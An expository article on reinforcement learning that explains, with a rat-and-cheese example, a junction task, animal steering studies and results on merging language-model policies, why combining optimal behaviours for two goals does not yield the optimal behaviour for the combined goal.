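# Why Composing Optimal Behaviours for Two Goals Does Not Yield Optimal Behaviour for the Combined Goal

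## A rat with two goals and three cheeses

To compose behaviours is to build a new behaviour from ones an agent already has. Suppose an agent (an animal, a person, a robot or a program) has found the best way to reach each of two goals separately, and now has to pursue both together. It can plan afresh for the pair, or it can try to combine the two solutions it has. Combining them is tempting because planning and learning take a lot of work. In reinforcement learning, the branch of computer science in which agents learn from numerical rewards by trial and error, an agent usually needs millions of samples of experience, according to *A Boolean Task Algebra for Reinforcement Learning* (Nangue Tasse, James and Rosman, 2020). *Fast reinforcement learning through the composition of behaviours* (Barreto, Hou and colleagues, 2020) likens a program that starts every task from nothing to a cook who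 must relearn chopping, peeling and stirring for each new recipe.

In general, though, two optimal behaviours do not combine into an optimal behaviour for both goals. Researchers in reinforcement learning, control theory and planning have encountered this problem in several forms. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) illustrates it with a picture of a rat and some cheese.

### The picture, with distances

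The picture has a big yellow cheese and two small ones, one blue and one pink. Goal A is to reach the big cheese and the blue one. Goal B is to reach the big cheese and the pink one. A dotted line marks the best route for each goal. Abel and Ho then combine the two behaviours, for instance by averaging them, and the rat heads straight for the big cheese and misses both small ones. In the last panel, they combine the goals first and then look for the best route, which reaches all three cheeses.

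Abel and Ho give no measurements, so the coordinates here are added for the arithmetic. The rat starts at (0, 0), the blue cheese is at (−2, 2), the pink one at (2, 2) and the big one at (0, 4). The rat has to finish at the big cheese. It completes goal A if it has eaten the blue cheese by then, goal B if it has eaten the pink one, and the combined goal if it has eaten both. Shorter walks are better.

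| What the rat does | Route | Length | Small cheeses eaten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour A | start, blue, big | 5.66 | blue |
| Behaviour B | start, pink, big | 5.66 | pink |
| Average of the two positions | start, big | 4 | none |
| Coin flip at the start | A's route or B's | 5.66 | one |
| Behaviour A, then behaviour B | start, blue, big, pink, big | 11.31 | both |
| Best route for the combined goal | start, blue, pink, big | 9.66 | both |

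Averaging the two behaviours sends the rat straight up, because A's leftward swing cancels B's rightward swing. When A would have the rat at (−1, 1), B would have it at (1, 1), and the mean is (0, 1). This is the shortest route in the table, but it reaches neither small cheese. The coin flip follows one of the two behaviours from start to finish, so the rat gets exactly one small cheese.

Running A and then B completes the combined goal, but the rat reaches the big cheese too early, walks back down for the pink one and climbs up again, which makes the trip 17% longer than necessary. The extra distance comes entirely from the rule about where to finish. Without that rule, the rat could stop at the pink cheese after 8.49 units, and no route would be shorter.

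The best route contains a stretch of 4 units, from blue to pink, that the rat never walks when it pursues A alone or B alone. The two behaviours could still produce this route. A rat that starts at the blue cheese with goal B crosses to the pink cheese and then goes up to the big one, so a rat that follows A until it has eaten the blue cheese, and B from then on, walks 9.66 units. But neither behaviour specifies that the rat should switch at the blue cheese, or which small cheese it should eat first. The order makes no difference in the symmetrical layout, but if the pink cheese is moved to (2, 1), pink first takes 9.19 units and blue first takes 10.56. Choosing the better order requires comparing these lengths, and the behaviours include only directions for walking.

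### States, policies and values

To make "best" precise, researchers describe a task as a Markov decision process. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, the third chapter of Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2018), sets out the parts. At each step the agent is in some state and chooses an action. It then moves to a new state, perhaps partly by chance, and receives a numerical reward, which may be zero or negative. The state has to contain everything about the past that affects the future, so the rat's state is its position together with a record of what it has eaten. With the combined goal, a rat at (0, 3) should walk up if it has eaten both small cheeses and turn round if it has eaten neither.

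A policy, written π, is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state, including states the agent may never visit. This is why behaviour B specified what a rat at the blue cheese would do.

The reward function expresses the goal. The textbook's "reward hypothesis" is that whatever we mean by a goal amounts to maximising the expected sum of rewards. For goal A, one could give the rat a reward of 1 on completion and 0 at all other times. On its own, this rewards a slow walk as much as a quick one, and it may not get the rat there at all. *Value Functions for Temporal Logic* (Sharpless et al., 2026) gives an example with two states, 0 and 1. The goal is to reach 1 at some time, and the agent can move to either state at every step. Staying at 0 scores as well as moving to 1, because the agent can always move later, so an agent that breaks the tie the wrong way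 stays at 0 for ever.

A discount factor, γ, removes the tie. It is a number below 1, and each step of delay multiplies a reward by it. The value of a state s under a policy π is the total discounted reward that the agent can expect from there:

V^π(s) = E[ r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … ], starting in s and following π.

The action value, Q^π(s, a), is the same total when the agent takes action a first and then follows π. An optimal policy, π*, has at least as high a value as any other policy in every state. A finite task always has at least one optimal policy and may have several, as the rat does when it can take either small cheese first.

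If the reward shrinks by a tenth for each unit the rat walks before its last bite (γ = 0.9), the best route for goal A is worth 0.9^5.66, or about 0.55, at the start. For the combined goal, the best route is worth 0.36, A followed by B is worth 0.30, and the averaged route earns nothing. When the rat has just eaten the blue cheese but not yet the pink, the best action depends on the goal. For goal A, heading for the big cheese has an action value of 0.74, against 0.49 for going by way of the pink one. For the combined goal, going to the pink cheese next has the higher value, 0.49, against 0.41 for going to the big cheese and having to come back.

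### Solving first or combining first

Abel and Ho condense the picture into one line:

π*_A ⊕ π*_B ≠ π*_(A⊕B)

The sign ⊕ stands for any form of composition. It joins policies on the left, where the agent solves each goal and then combines the solutions, and goals on the right, where the agent combines the goals and then solves once. A sensible way of joining goals may have no counterpart among ways of joining policies.

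This is awkward because of two properties that Abel and Ho take to be central to goals. One is that goals control rational behaviour. Someone who means to run the Boston marathon draws up a training plan, eats well and turns up at the start, and may override a habit or a passing desire to do so. The other is that goals compose, both with each other and with knowledge. A runner who also wants to avoid injury still trains but lengthens the runs gradually, and adds stretching to the routine on learning that it prevents injury. The new training plan is hardly a blend of the plans for each goal alone. The surest way to avoid a running injury, taken by itself, is not to run, and mixing that with marathon training by doing half the training would prepare the runner poorly. So although goals combine easily and each one governs behaviour, the behaviours do not combine in the same way.

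Abel and Ho propose to think about this as linguists think about syntax and semantics, that is, about the form of expressions and their meaning. In a language the two do keep step, at least on the traditional view: the meaning of a sentence depends only on the meanings of its parts and on how they fit together. The logician Richard Montague turned this into an equation in 1970, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compositionality* (2004) gives as

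m(F(e₁, …, e_k)) = G(m(e₁), …, m(e_k)).

Here F is a grammatical rule that builds an expression out of parts, m assigns meanings, and G is a matching rule that works on the meanings alone. Suppose the parts are goals, F combines them, and m gives the optimal policy for each goal. For the equation to hold, some G must produce the combined goal's optimal policy from the optimal policies for the separate goals. The rat example shows that averaging is not that G, but it does not by itself rule out every other candidate. That requires two pairs of goals that have the same pair of optimal policies but whose combinations have different optimal policies. Such pairs exist because a policy omits how much better the best action was than the next best.

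Abel and Ho take the meaning of a goal to be a preference ordering over policies, which is not quite the same as the optimal policy. They treat rewards, and the values that rewards add up to, as the form that expresses this ordering, though some preferences can't be expressed by any ordinary reward function. A reward of 7 means nothing on its own, and stretching or shifting a whole scale of utilities changes none of the choices that follow from it. Two goals can therefore differ in form but have the same meaning, like an active sentence and its passive version. "Eat out less" and "cook at home more" mean nearly the same thing, but the second is easier to plan with, because thinking of one dish to cook is simpler than thinking of all the restaurants to avoid.

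### What "both goals" can mean

"Reach the big cheese while collecting both small ones" is only one way to combine A and B. Other authors combine goals differently, and the choice matters because each route that failed above is the right answer under some other combination.

A common reading is the weighted sum. Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2021), in *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, give each policy a list of values, one for each goal. If the user's preferences are linear, positive weights that add up to 1 reduce the list to a single number:

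u = w_A·V_A + w_B·V_B

Suppose the rat's two goals each have a weight of ½, and the rat is rewarded for each goal as soon as it completes it. The 9.66 route completes both at the same moment and is worth 0.36. Behaviour A followed by behaviour B completes A after 5.66 units and B after 11.31, so it is worth ½ × 0.55 + ½ × 0.30, or about 0.43. The longer walk is therefore optimal for this combined goal. Weighted sums suit goals that trade against each other at a fixed rate, as goods with market prices do. They cannot express "both or nothing", because a rat that eats the blue cheese, reaches the big one and then stops would still score 0.28. Preferences of that kind need a nonlinear function of the values, and Hayes and colleagues point out that building such a function into the reward breaks the step-by-step addition that many standard algorithms depend on.

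Collecting both, the reading in Abel and Ho's picture, corresponds to "eventually A and eventually B" in control theory. So and colleagues write goals of this sort in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what happens over time, and score a route by how well it satisfies the statement. "Eventually" takes the best score along the route, and "and" takes the lower of two scores. Leave the big cheese aside for a moment, and let a be minus the rat's distance from the blue cheese and b minus its distance from the pink one. Two goals that sound alike then come apart:

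- eventually a, and eventually b: min( max over time of a, max over time of b )
- eventually, a and b at once: max over time of min( a, b )

Any route that touches both small cheeses gets the full score of 0 on the first measure. No route can score better than −2 on the second, because every point is at least 2 units from one of the cheeses, and only the point (0, 2) earns that score. The averaged route passes through this point, so it gets as near as possible to both cheeses at the same time, although it does not collect them.

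The first of these goals requires memory, which the rat at (0, 3) also needed, and for this reason So and colleagues build policies that depend on the history of states. Their construction handles "or" between any two goals it covers, but it handles "and" only in special cases, mainly where one side is a plain condition on the present state. With two cheeses, this limit can be avoided by rewriting "both" as "blue and later pink, or pink and later blue", but three small cheeses already have six possible orders.

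Eating either the blue cheese or the pink one is a much easier goal than eating both. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, call this combining goals in parallel, as opposed to in sequence, where A has to come before B. The rat can take either route, so a coin flip is as good a way to choose as any. The coin flip can also seem to achieve "both" if one looks only at averages, because over a hundred trials the rat eats about fifty blue cheeses and fifty pink ones, but it never eats one of each in the same trial. Hayes and colleagues separate the two cases by asking whether the user cares about the outcome of each run or the average over many. A commuter, for example, may be content to balance cost against comfort over a month, or may want the balance on every trip. The rat's goal of eating both cheeses has to be met on each run.

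On the remaining reading, a single outcome has to satisfy both goals. Nangue Tasse and colleagues treat a goal as a set of acceptable endings, with a high reward for finishing inside the set and a low one for finishing outside it. In their example, one task is to reach the left side of a plane and the other is to reach the bottom. "Either" gives each ending the higher of its two rewards. "Both" gives it the lower, so only the bottom left corner gets a high reward. Earlier researchers had often averaged the rewards to approximate "both", but in this example averaging also gives some reward to the top left and the bottom right, which satisfy only one task each.

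The rat's combined goal fits this pattern if what it has eaten counts as part of the ending. "At the big cheese, with blue and pink both eaten" is then an acceptable ending for both A and B. Ordinary values for A and B still don't help the rat find it, because they reflect only the nearest acceptable ending, which for A is the one with only the blue cheese eaten. Nangue Tasse and colleagues therefore have the agent learn how to reach every possible ending, which prepares it for the combined goal in advance. Their proof also assumes that the results of actions are certain. They found little loss when they dropped that assumption in experiments, but Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof (2026), in *A Goal-Set Characterization of Task Composition in the Boolean Task Algebra*, give a counterexample showing that when results depend on chance, optimal composition may have to consider a number of policies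 that grows exponentially with the number of goals.

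## Averaging two behaviours, and why the behaviours alone are not enough

An average is the most obvious candidate for the ⊕ on the left of Abel and Ho's line, but there are at least three ways to average. Suppose policy A has the rat step forward and to the left, and policy B has it step forward and to the right.

- To average the movements, the rat works out both steps and takes the mean, which is straight ahead.
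- To mix the action probabilities, it flips a coin in every state and takes either A's step or B's.
- To draw a policy, it flips the coin once, at the start, and follows the policy that comes up until the end.

Baram, Tennenholtz and Mannor (2021), in *Maximum Entropy Reinforcement Learning with Mixture Policies*, divide mixtures in much the same way. Their action mixtures merge the outputs of several policies into one action, while their step mixtures and episodic mixtures use one policy at a time, for a step or a whole run respectively. Mixing probabilities and drawing a policy look identical on the first step, because either way the rat goes left half the time and right half the time, but they can differ a great deal from the second step on.

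### Averaging movements

Averaging works only for actions that are quantities, such as headings, speeds or temperatures, and not for actions like opening a door or answering a phone.

When two actions can be averaged, the average is sometimes optimal. Suppose two people share a room. One prefers 18 degrees and the other 22, and each person's discomfort grows with the square of the distance from the preferred temperature. Their total discomfort is smallest at 20 degrees, halfway between the two. But if the second person's discomfort grows three times as fast, the best setting is 21, which can't be worked out from the preferred temperatures alone. So even when averaging works, the right weights depend on how much worse the result is for each goal when the action differs from the best one for that goal.

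The cheese is a harder case because the rat gets no reward for coming close to a cheese. Averaging the two recorded walks brought the rat to the big cheese, but averaging the two policies at each step, from the rat's current position, does worse. Until the rat has eaten something, policy A moves it towards the blue cheese and policy B moves it towards the pink one. When the rat is level with both, A's move is directly left and B's is directly right. These average to no movement, so the rat stops halfway between the small cheeses and never reaches the big one.

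Some animals do average directions, though only for part of the way. *The geometry of decision-making in individuals and collectives* (Sridhar, Li and colleagues, 2021) reports how fruit flies, desert locusts and young zebrafish approached two or three identical targets in virtual reality. The insects saw black pillars in a white world. Flies and locusts naturally head for upright shapes, which may be places to land. The experiments used 60 tethered flies, half with two pillars and half with three, and 156 locusts, 122 of which entered the analysis. Zebrafish are social, so their targets were virtual fish swimming side by side, and 198 of the real fish had two virtual fish to follow.

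When there were two pillars, most of the insects set off in the average of the two directions. The angle between the pillars widened as they approached, and at about 110° for flies and 90° for locusts, they turned abruptly towards one pillar, apparently at random. Poor eyesight does not explain the delay, since flies can resolve angles of about 8° and locusts about 2°. The insects' headings pointed between the pillars, which is evidence against the possibility that they looked at each pillar in turn and only their average path ran down the middle. About 30% of the insects went straight to a pillar. With three pillars, most first eliminated one of the outer two and later chose between the remaining two. The zebrafish swam midway behind two virtual fish when these were close together, and behind one of them when they were far apart.

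The compromise adds little to the journey. The pillars stood 5 units from the start and 60° apart (Gorbonos, Gov and Couzin, 2023, *The Geometrical Structure of Bifurcations During Spatial Decision-Making*). An insect that follows the midline until the critical angle and then turns sharply travels 5.63 units if it turns at 110°, 13% more than the direct route, and 5.37 units if it turns at 90°, 7% more. If it kept averaging, it would end up between the pillars, like the rat.

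Sridhar and colleagues explain the switch with a model in which groups of neurons each represent the direction of one target. Groups with similar directions excite each other, groups with very different directions inhibit each other, and the animal moves along the mean direction of all the active neurons. For two directions an angle θ apart, the strength of the interaction is

J = cos( π · (θ/π)^ν ),

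where ν is a tuning parameter. With ν = 1, excitation turns into inhibition at 90°, and with ν = ½ it does so at 45°. While the targets are close together in view, both groups stay active and the mean points between them. Later, one group silences the other. The delay may be useful, because just before the switch the model becomes very sensitive to small differences between the targets, which helps it to pick the better one.

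Later studies mostly support the existence of a switch but offer different explanations for it. *Selective decision-making and collective behavior of fish* reproduces the main features of the zebrafish results with a model in which a fish's visual attention moves from one neighbour to another. The pigeons in *Gap selection and steering during obstacle avoidance in pigeons* also flew down the middle before turning into one of two gaps. However, a delay between seeing and steering can postpone a turn, so a bird may decide before it turns.

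The result for three targets is less secure in theory. Strickland and Bernoff (2026), in *A weighted model of perception and decision-making between targets of finite size*, gave the targets a width instead of treating them as points. Their model still switches between two targets, but with three it no longer eliminates them one by one. An animal whose heading varies only slightly goes mostly to the middle target.

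In all of these experiments, reaching either target was enough, so they concern abandoning a compromise in time rather than collecting two things. The closest case to collecting both is in *Harmonic Theory of Behavior* (2026), where simulated animals often go back and forth between the targets after reaching them. Fruit flies do the same in a laboratory test called Buridan's paradigm.

### Flipping a coin at every step

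Mixing action probabilities avoids the dead point between two targets, because the rat always takes a step from one of the policies. But the next step may undo it.

A rat starts in the middle of a corridor with a cheese at each end, five cells away. Goal A rewards eating the left cheese and goal B the right one, and eating either ends the task. Policy A always goes left and policy B always goes right. If the rat picks one policy at random at the start and follows it, it eats after 5 steps. If it flips a coin before every step to choose between the policies, it needs 25 steps on average.

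To derive the 25, number the cells from −5 to 5 and let T(x) be the expected number of steps from cell x. The rat takes one step and is then equally likely to be in either neighbouring cell, so

T(x) = 1 + ½·T(x − 1) + ½·T(x + 1), with T(−5) = T(5) = 0.

The solution is T(x) = 25 − x², which is 25 in the middle. In general, when each cheese is n cells away, the rat reaches one in n steps with a single policy and in n² steps on average with coin flips. If the cheeses were 100 cells away, coin flips would take an average of 10,000 steps.

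Both rats eat the left cheese half the time and the right cheese the other half. They differ only in how long they take, which matters under discounting. Suppose each cheese is worth 1 and γ = 0.9. On the sum of the two goals, policies A and B are each worth 0.9⁴, or about 0.66, at the start, because the reward comes on the fifth step. Their mixture is worth 0.21. An average of two equally good policies can therefore be much worse than either.

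*Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (2017) uses the term dithering for a related method, in which a learning program explores by randomly altering the actions that currently look best. *Generalization and Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (2014) shows how poorly this can work when time is short. An agent starts at one end of a chain of N states and has N − 1 steps, so it reaches the reward at the far end only if it goes right at every step. If it flips a coin at each step, its chance of getting there is at most 1 in 2^(N−1), which halves with each extra state. With a deadline of five steps in the corridor, the rat that draws one policy always eats, while the rat that flips a coin in every cell eats one time in sixteen.

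Random mixing is not harmful in itself. Ortner, in *Combinations and Mixtures of Optimal Policies in Unichain Markov Decision Processes*, considers several policies that are all optimal for the same goal, the highest long-run average reward per step. If every state can be reached from every other under any policy, the agent can follow different policies in different states, or choose among them at random on each visit, and still behave optimally.

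Without that condition, even two optimal policies for a single goal can combine into a poor one. Ortner's example has two states and two actions. Staying put gives a reward of 1 per step, while wandering gives no reward and leads to either state with equal chance. A policy that stays in the first state and wanders in the second soon reaches the first state and remains there, so its average reward is 1 per step, the maximum. The policy that wanders in the first state and stays in the second does equally well. But an agent that follows each policy in the state where it wanders will wander in both states and get no reward.

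A state-by-state combination of two policies can also do better than either policy alone. In another of Ortner's examples, the agent alternates between two states, each with one action that gives a reward of 1 and one that gives 0. One policy takes the rewarded action only in the first state and the other only in the second, so each has an average reward of ½. Following the first policy in the first state and the second policy in the second raises the average to 1. But the agent has to know the rewards to choose which policy to follow in each state.

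### Flipping the coin once

Drawing a policy at the start and keeping it is the easiest kind of averaging to analyse. Once the rat has drawn policy A, everything goes as if it had chosen A outright. If it draws A with probability w, the value is therefore

V = w·V^(π_A) + (1 − w)·V^(π_B).

*Multi-Environment POMDPs with Finite-Horizon Objectives* (2026) gives the corresponding identity for tasks in which the agent sees only part of the state. It holds for any reward function, as long as the same one is used to evaluate both policies, so for the combined goal, V^(π_A) must include any reward policy A earns for goal B.

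A draw thus earns the average of the two policies' values on the combined goal, weighted by the odds. It can't do better than the better policy or worse than the worse one, whereas coin flips in the corridor do worse than both. If both policies are poor at the combined goal, a draw between them is also poor, whatever odds the agent sets.

### Counting visits

How much better another policy might be depends on what else the agent could do. To compare all policies at once, researchers replace each policy by a list of how often it makes the agent take each action in each state. This list is the occupancy measure. With discounting, a visit at step t counts as γ^t:

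d^π(s, a) = Σ_t γ^t · P(the agent is in s and takes a at step t), for t = 0, 1, 2, …

The value of the policy from the start is then

V^π = Σ_(s,a) d^π(s, a) · r(s, a).

A policy's value is the sum of its discounted visits, each multiplied by the corresponding reward. *Compositional Planning for Logically Constrained Multi-Agent Markov Decision Processes* (2024) gives the version without discounting, for tasks of a fixed length. Changing the goal changes the rewards but not the policy's visits, so a policy's value for the sum of two goals is the sum of its values for each. Choosing between two policies at random averages their occupancy measures as well as their values.

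An agent can't visit states as often as it likes, since it has to get to them first. The visits to a state must equal the arrivals there, so for every state s′

Σ_a d(s′, a) = start(s′) + γ · Σ_(s,a) P(s′ | s, a) · d(s, a),

where start(s′) is 1 for the starting state and 0 for the others. No entry can be negative. Any list that satisfies these conditions belongs to some policy, which one recovers by dividing the visits to each state among its actions in proportion.

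The conditions are all linear, so the achievable lists form a polytope, a flat-sided solid that usually has many more than three dimensions. Its corners are deterministic policies, which never randomise. Luo and Pappas (2026), in *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes*, prove this for long-run averages and show that neighbouring corners differ in the action they take in exactly one state. For discounted rewards, Li, Ju and Shroff (2024), in *How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?*, prove that the values a policy can earn on several goals also form a polytope with deterministic policies at its corners.

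A linear function on such a solid always reaches its highest value at one or more corners. The optimal policy for goal A is one corner and the optimal policy for goal B is another. Choosing between these policies at random gives a behaviour on the straight line joining the two corners. The best corner for the combined goal may be a third one, far from this line.

Mixing action probabilities also produces a point in the polytope, but each policy's weight at that point generally differs from its mixing probability. Luo and Pappas give a formula for two deterministic policies that differ in a single state. Suppose the first policy is in that state for half of all steps and the second for a tenth. The agent then takes 2 steps on average to return to the state after the first policy's action, and 10 after the second's. If it chooses each action with probability 1/2 on every visit, only 2 of every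 12 steps on average follow the first policy's action, so the first policy has weight 1/6 and the second 5/6. To weight the policies equally, the agent would have to choose the first policy's action with probability 5/6.

### The junction

A small task shows how much a third corner can add. The agent starts at a junction, S, which has two exits. Exit X gives a reward of 10 for goal A and 0 for goal B, and exit Y gives 0 for goal A and 10 for goal B. A passage leads from S to a second place, M, where the agent can go back to S or leave by a third exit, Z, which gives 8 for each goal. Moving between S and M gives no reward, leaving by any exit ends the task, and γ is 0.9.

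An agent with goal A alone leaves S by X. If it is at M, it goes back to S, because 10 one step later is worth 9 and Z gives only 8. Likewise, an agent with goal B alone leaves S by Y and goes back to S from M. Neither policy uses the passage from S or the exit at Z.

| Route from S | Value for goal A | Value for goal B | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave by X (policy A) | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Leave by Y (policy B) | 0 | 10 | 10 |
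| Passage, then Z, if Z pays 8 for each goal | 7.2 | 7.2 | 14.4 |
| Passage, then Z, if Z pays 4 for each goal | 3.6 | 3.6 | 7.2 |

Each base policy earns 10 on the sum of the two goals, as does any random draw between them or a coin flip at S, whatever the odds. Going through the passage to Z earns 0.9 × 16 = 14.4, which is 44% more. Z is a good second choice for both goals, though the best exit for neither, and the base policies contain no information about second choices.

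If Z gives a reward of 4 for each goal instead of 8, the agent with goal A still leaves by X and still goes back to S from M. The agent with goal B doesn't change its behaviour either. But for the summed goal, the passage now has a value of only 7.2, so leaving by X or Y is best. The two versions of the task have the same pair of optimal policies but need different behaviour for the summed goal. This rules out every candidate for G in Montague's equation, because any rule that receives only the two policies must give the same answer for both versions.

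This does not depend on ties, because each base policy is the only optimal one for its goal. It also depends little on the exact numbers. The base policies stay the same as long as the reward at Z is below 9 for each goal, while the best route for the sum changes when that reward is about 5.56.

A rule that takes the passage to Z with probability 0.61 and otherwise leaves by X falls about 1.7 short of the best result in both versions. No other probability gives a smaller worst-case shortfall. An agent that also knew the action values could tell the versions apart, because at M, leaving by Z has a value of 8 for each goal in one version and 4 in the other.

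For some users, drawing at random between the base policies is best. Suppose the reward for Z is 4, and a user who faces the task many times wants the lower of the two goals' averages to be as high as possible. Drawing X or Y with equal odds gives each goal an average of 5, whereas Z gives each 3.6. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) points out that such draws can reach any point on the outer surface between the values of deterministic policies. Luo and Pappas add that a draw among as many deterministic policies as there are goals is enough, provided that the user's satisfaction rises whenever one goal does better and the others do no worse. The draw must still use the right policies, though. When the reward for Z is 8, this user should always take the passage, which gives each goal 7.2.

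### The general result

*Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2024) proves a general version of the junction argument. The paper concerns language models, which are programs that assign a probability to each possible response to a prompt. If a whole response is treated as a single action, each prompt is a task with one decision. A base policy is a model trained for one reward function, such as a score for helpfulness, and the combined goal is a weighted sum of the reward functions. Training usually penalises departures from a reference policy, which is the model before this stage of training.

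The simplest example has no penalty and four possible responses. The first scores 1 for goal A and −1 for goal B, and the second scores −1 for A and 1 for B. One of the other two, the compromise, scores ½ for both goals, and the other scores 0 for both. The optimal policy for A always gives the first response, and the optimal policy for B always gives the second. With the goals weighted equally, each policy averages 0, while the compromise averages ½. Neither policy changes depending on whether the compromise is the third response or the fourth, so a merging rule that uses only the two policies can't reliably pick it.

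Theorem 3 extends this to every merging rule, including averages and products, that receives only the reference policy, the base policies and the weights. It assumes at least two goals, at least four responses and a condition on the penalty that is discussed below. Then for any amount C, however large, there are reward functions for which each base policy is optimal for its own goal, but the merged policy falls short of some other policy by at least C, both on the weighted reward and on the weighted reward minus the penalty.

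In the proof, Shi and colleagues choose the rewards after the rule's output is known. Suppose there are N responses, all equally likely under the reference policy. The first base policy always gives response 1, the second always gives response 2, and the rule combines them into a merged policy. Among the other N − 2 responses, at least one has a probability of no more than 1/(N − 2) under the merged policy. Shi and colleagues give the least likely of these the highest average score across the two goals, and give every other response the same lower average. They also make the reward for response 1 under the first goal, and for response 2 under the second, high enough that both base policies stay optimal. The rule's input is unchanged, so it produces the same merged policy, which rarely gives the response with the highest average score.

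Rewards can be arbitrarily large, so the size of C means little by itself. A more interpretable measure is the fraction of the possible gain that the rule misses, which is at least (N − 3)/(N − 2). With four responses, the rule misses at least half of what the compromise would add, and with 102 responses, at least 99%. These are worst cases, and the theorem doesn't show how often real reward functions come close to them.

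The penalty part of the published proof assumes that the merged policy always gives a single response, but a merged policy may not. The result holds without this assumption because, in the proof's set-up, the penalties of any two policies differ by at most a fixed amount, so slightly larger rewards make up for the difference.

The condition on the penalty concerns what happens as a response becomes very unlikely. Shi and colleagues consider penalties of the form

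β · E[ f( π(y) / π_ref(y) ) ], with y drawn from the reference policy π_ref,

where β sets the strength of the penalty and f is a convex function, one that curves upwards or is straight, with f(1) = 0. Theorem 3 applies when the slope of f at zero is finite. With the chi-squared penalty, for instance, f(x) = (x − 1)² and the slope at zero is −2. Cutting a response's last bit of probability then costs only a limited amount, so a large enough reward elsewhere pushes it to exactly zero. A poor response and a good second choice both end up at zero, and the policy no longer distinguishes them.

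If the slope of f at zero is infinite, Shi and colleagues call f a barrier function, and the theorem does not apply. The KL penalty, the usual choice in training language models, is a barrier function. Its f is x·log x, whose slope, log x + 1, falls without limit as x approaches zero. Every response that the reference policy might give therefore keeps some probability, and the amount depends on the response's reward.

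## Adding up the scores that each goal gives to actions

Action values measure how good the second-best action is, so an agent could have one learner for each goal and let each learner output these values instead of an action.

Russell and Zimdars (2003), in *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, studied this design. Each learner has its own reward function and reports an action value for every action available in the current state. An arbitrator adds up the reports and takes the action with the highest total:

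Q_sum(s, a) = Q_A(s, a) + Q_B(s, a).

If one goal matters more than the other, its scores can be given more weight. The combined goal here is always a weighted sum of rewards. An agent that has already solved each goal separately has both sets of scores, so it only needs to add them to compose the two behaviours.

### The junction again

The table lists the action values at the junction when Z gives a reward of 8 for each goal and γ is 0.9. The last column shows each action's true value for the summed goal if the agent acts optimally afterwards.

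| Place and action | Goal A | Goal B | Sum | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S, leave by X | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| S, leave by Y | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| S, take the passage | 8.1 | 8.1 | 16.2 | 14.4 |
| M, leave by Z | 8 | 8 | 16 | 16 |
| M, go back to S | 9 | 9 | 18 | 12.96 |

At S, the passage has the highest sum, and taking it is the right choice. At M, going back has a sum of 18 and Z has a sum of 16, so the agent returns to S and takes the passage again. It moves back and forth forever and earns nothing, although either base policy would have earned 10.

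If Z gives a reward of 4 instead of 8, its sum falls to 8 and no other sum changes, so the agent still follows the same loop. Averaging the action values would halve every sum and leave the loop unchanged.

### Why the sum is too high

The two 9s for going back to S come from incompatible plans. After going back, the agent leaves by X for goal A and by Y for goal B. Adding the scores counts both exits, although the agent can use only one.

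The same thing can happen in any task. Under a given policy π, the value of the summed goal is V^π_A + V^π_B, and neither term can exceed the optimal value for its own goal. This is true of every policy, including the best one for the sum, so

V*_(A+B)(s) ≤ V*_A(s) + V*_B(s).

The two sides are equal if some single policy is optimal for both goals from s onwards. Otherwise the right-hand side is too high. Laroche, Fatemi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning*, trace the excess to the order of two operations. Adding the separate optimal action values gives

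Q*_A(s, a) + Q*_B(s, a) = E[ r_A + r_B + γ·( max_a′ Q*_A(s′, a′) + max_b′ Q*_B(s′, b′) ) ],

where s′ is the next state. Each learner picks its own best next action, a′ or b′, as if it alone would be in control from then on. The correct equation for the summed goal adds first and then takes one maximum, over a single action. A sum of maxima is never smaller than the maximum of the sum, and it is larger whenever no single action is best for both learners.

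Overestimation can change the ranking of actions only if it raises some scores more than others. In the junction, the sum is exact for the three exits, 1.8 too high for the passage and 5.04 too high for going back. It is exact for the exits because no further actions follow, so the two goals cannot require different ones. The agent therefore overrates actions that put off the decision.

The inequality still gives a useful upper bound on the combined goal's optimal value. If rewards are never negative, the larger of the two separate optimal values gives a lower bound, and an agent can safely discard an action whose upper bound is below another action's lower bound. Singh and Cohn used these bounds to merge tasks in 1998, with an ordinary learning algorithm choosing among the remaining actions.

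### Learners that evaluate the policy in use

Russell and Zimdars compared two learning rules. In Q-learning, a learner moves its estimate of Q(s, a) towards the reward it has just received plus γ times its highest estimate for any next action. In Sarsa (short for state, action, reward, state, action), it instead uses its estimate for the action that the agent actually takes next. They found that the agent reaches an optimal policy for the summed goal if every learner uses Sarsa, but that Q-learning leads to suboptimal behaviour.

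The correction can be worked out by hand for the junction, using exact evaluation instead of gradual learning. Suppose the agent starts in the loop, where it earns nothing. Both learners then assign a value of 0 to the passage and to going back from M. The summed values are 16 for Z and 10 for X, so the arbitrator changes the policy to take X from S and Z from M. The learners evaluate this new policy. Reaching M is now worth 8 for each goal, which raises the value of the passage to 7.2 + 7.2 = 14.4, above the 10 for X. Going back from M is worth 9 for goal A and 0 for goal B, well below the 16 for Z. The arbitrator therefore switches to the passage followed by Z, and no later evaluation changes that choice.

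This works because action values for the same policy always add up exactly. But the agent could not have had these values beforehand. The learner for goal A ends with 7.2 for the passage, down from 8.1 when it solved its goal alone. It has to evaluate a policy that exists only once the goals have been combined, so the learners are solving the combined task jointly. This corresponds to the right-hand side of Abel and Ho's inequality, where the goals are combined before solving.

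### Attractors

Laroche and colleagues give a smaller example than the junction. An agent can stay where it is, collect a reward r₁ for goal 1 or collect r₂ for goal 2, and collecting either reward ends the task. Staying has a sum of γr₁ + γr₂, because each learner expects to collect its own reward one step later. The agent therefore stays for ever if

γ > r₁/(r₁ + r₂) and γ > r₂/(r₁ + r₂).

When the rewards are equal, any γ above ½ is enough. When γ is 0.9, the agent escapes only if one reward is at least nine times the other.

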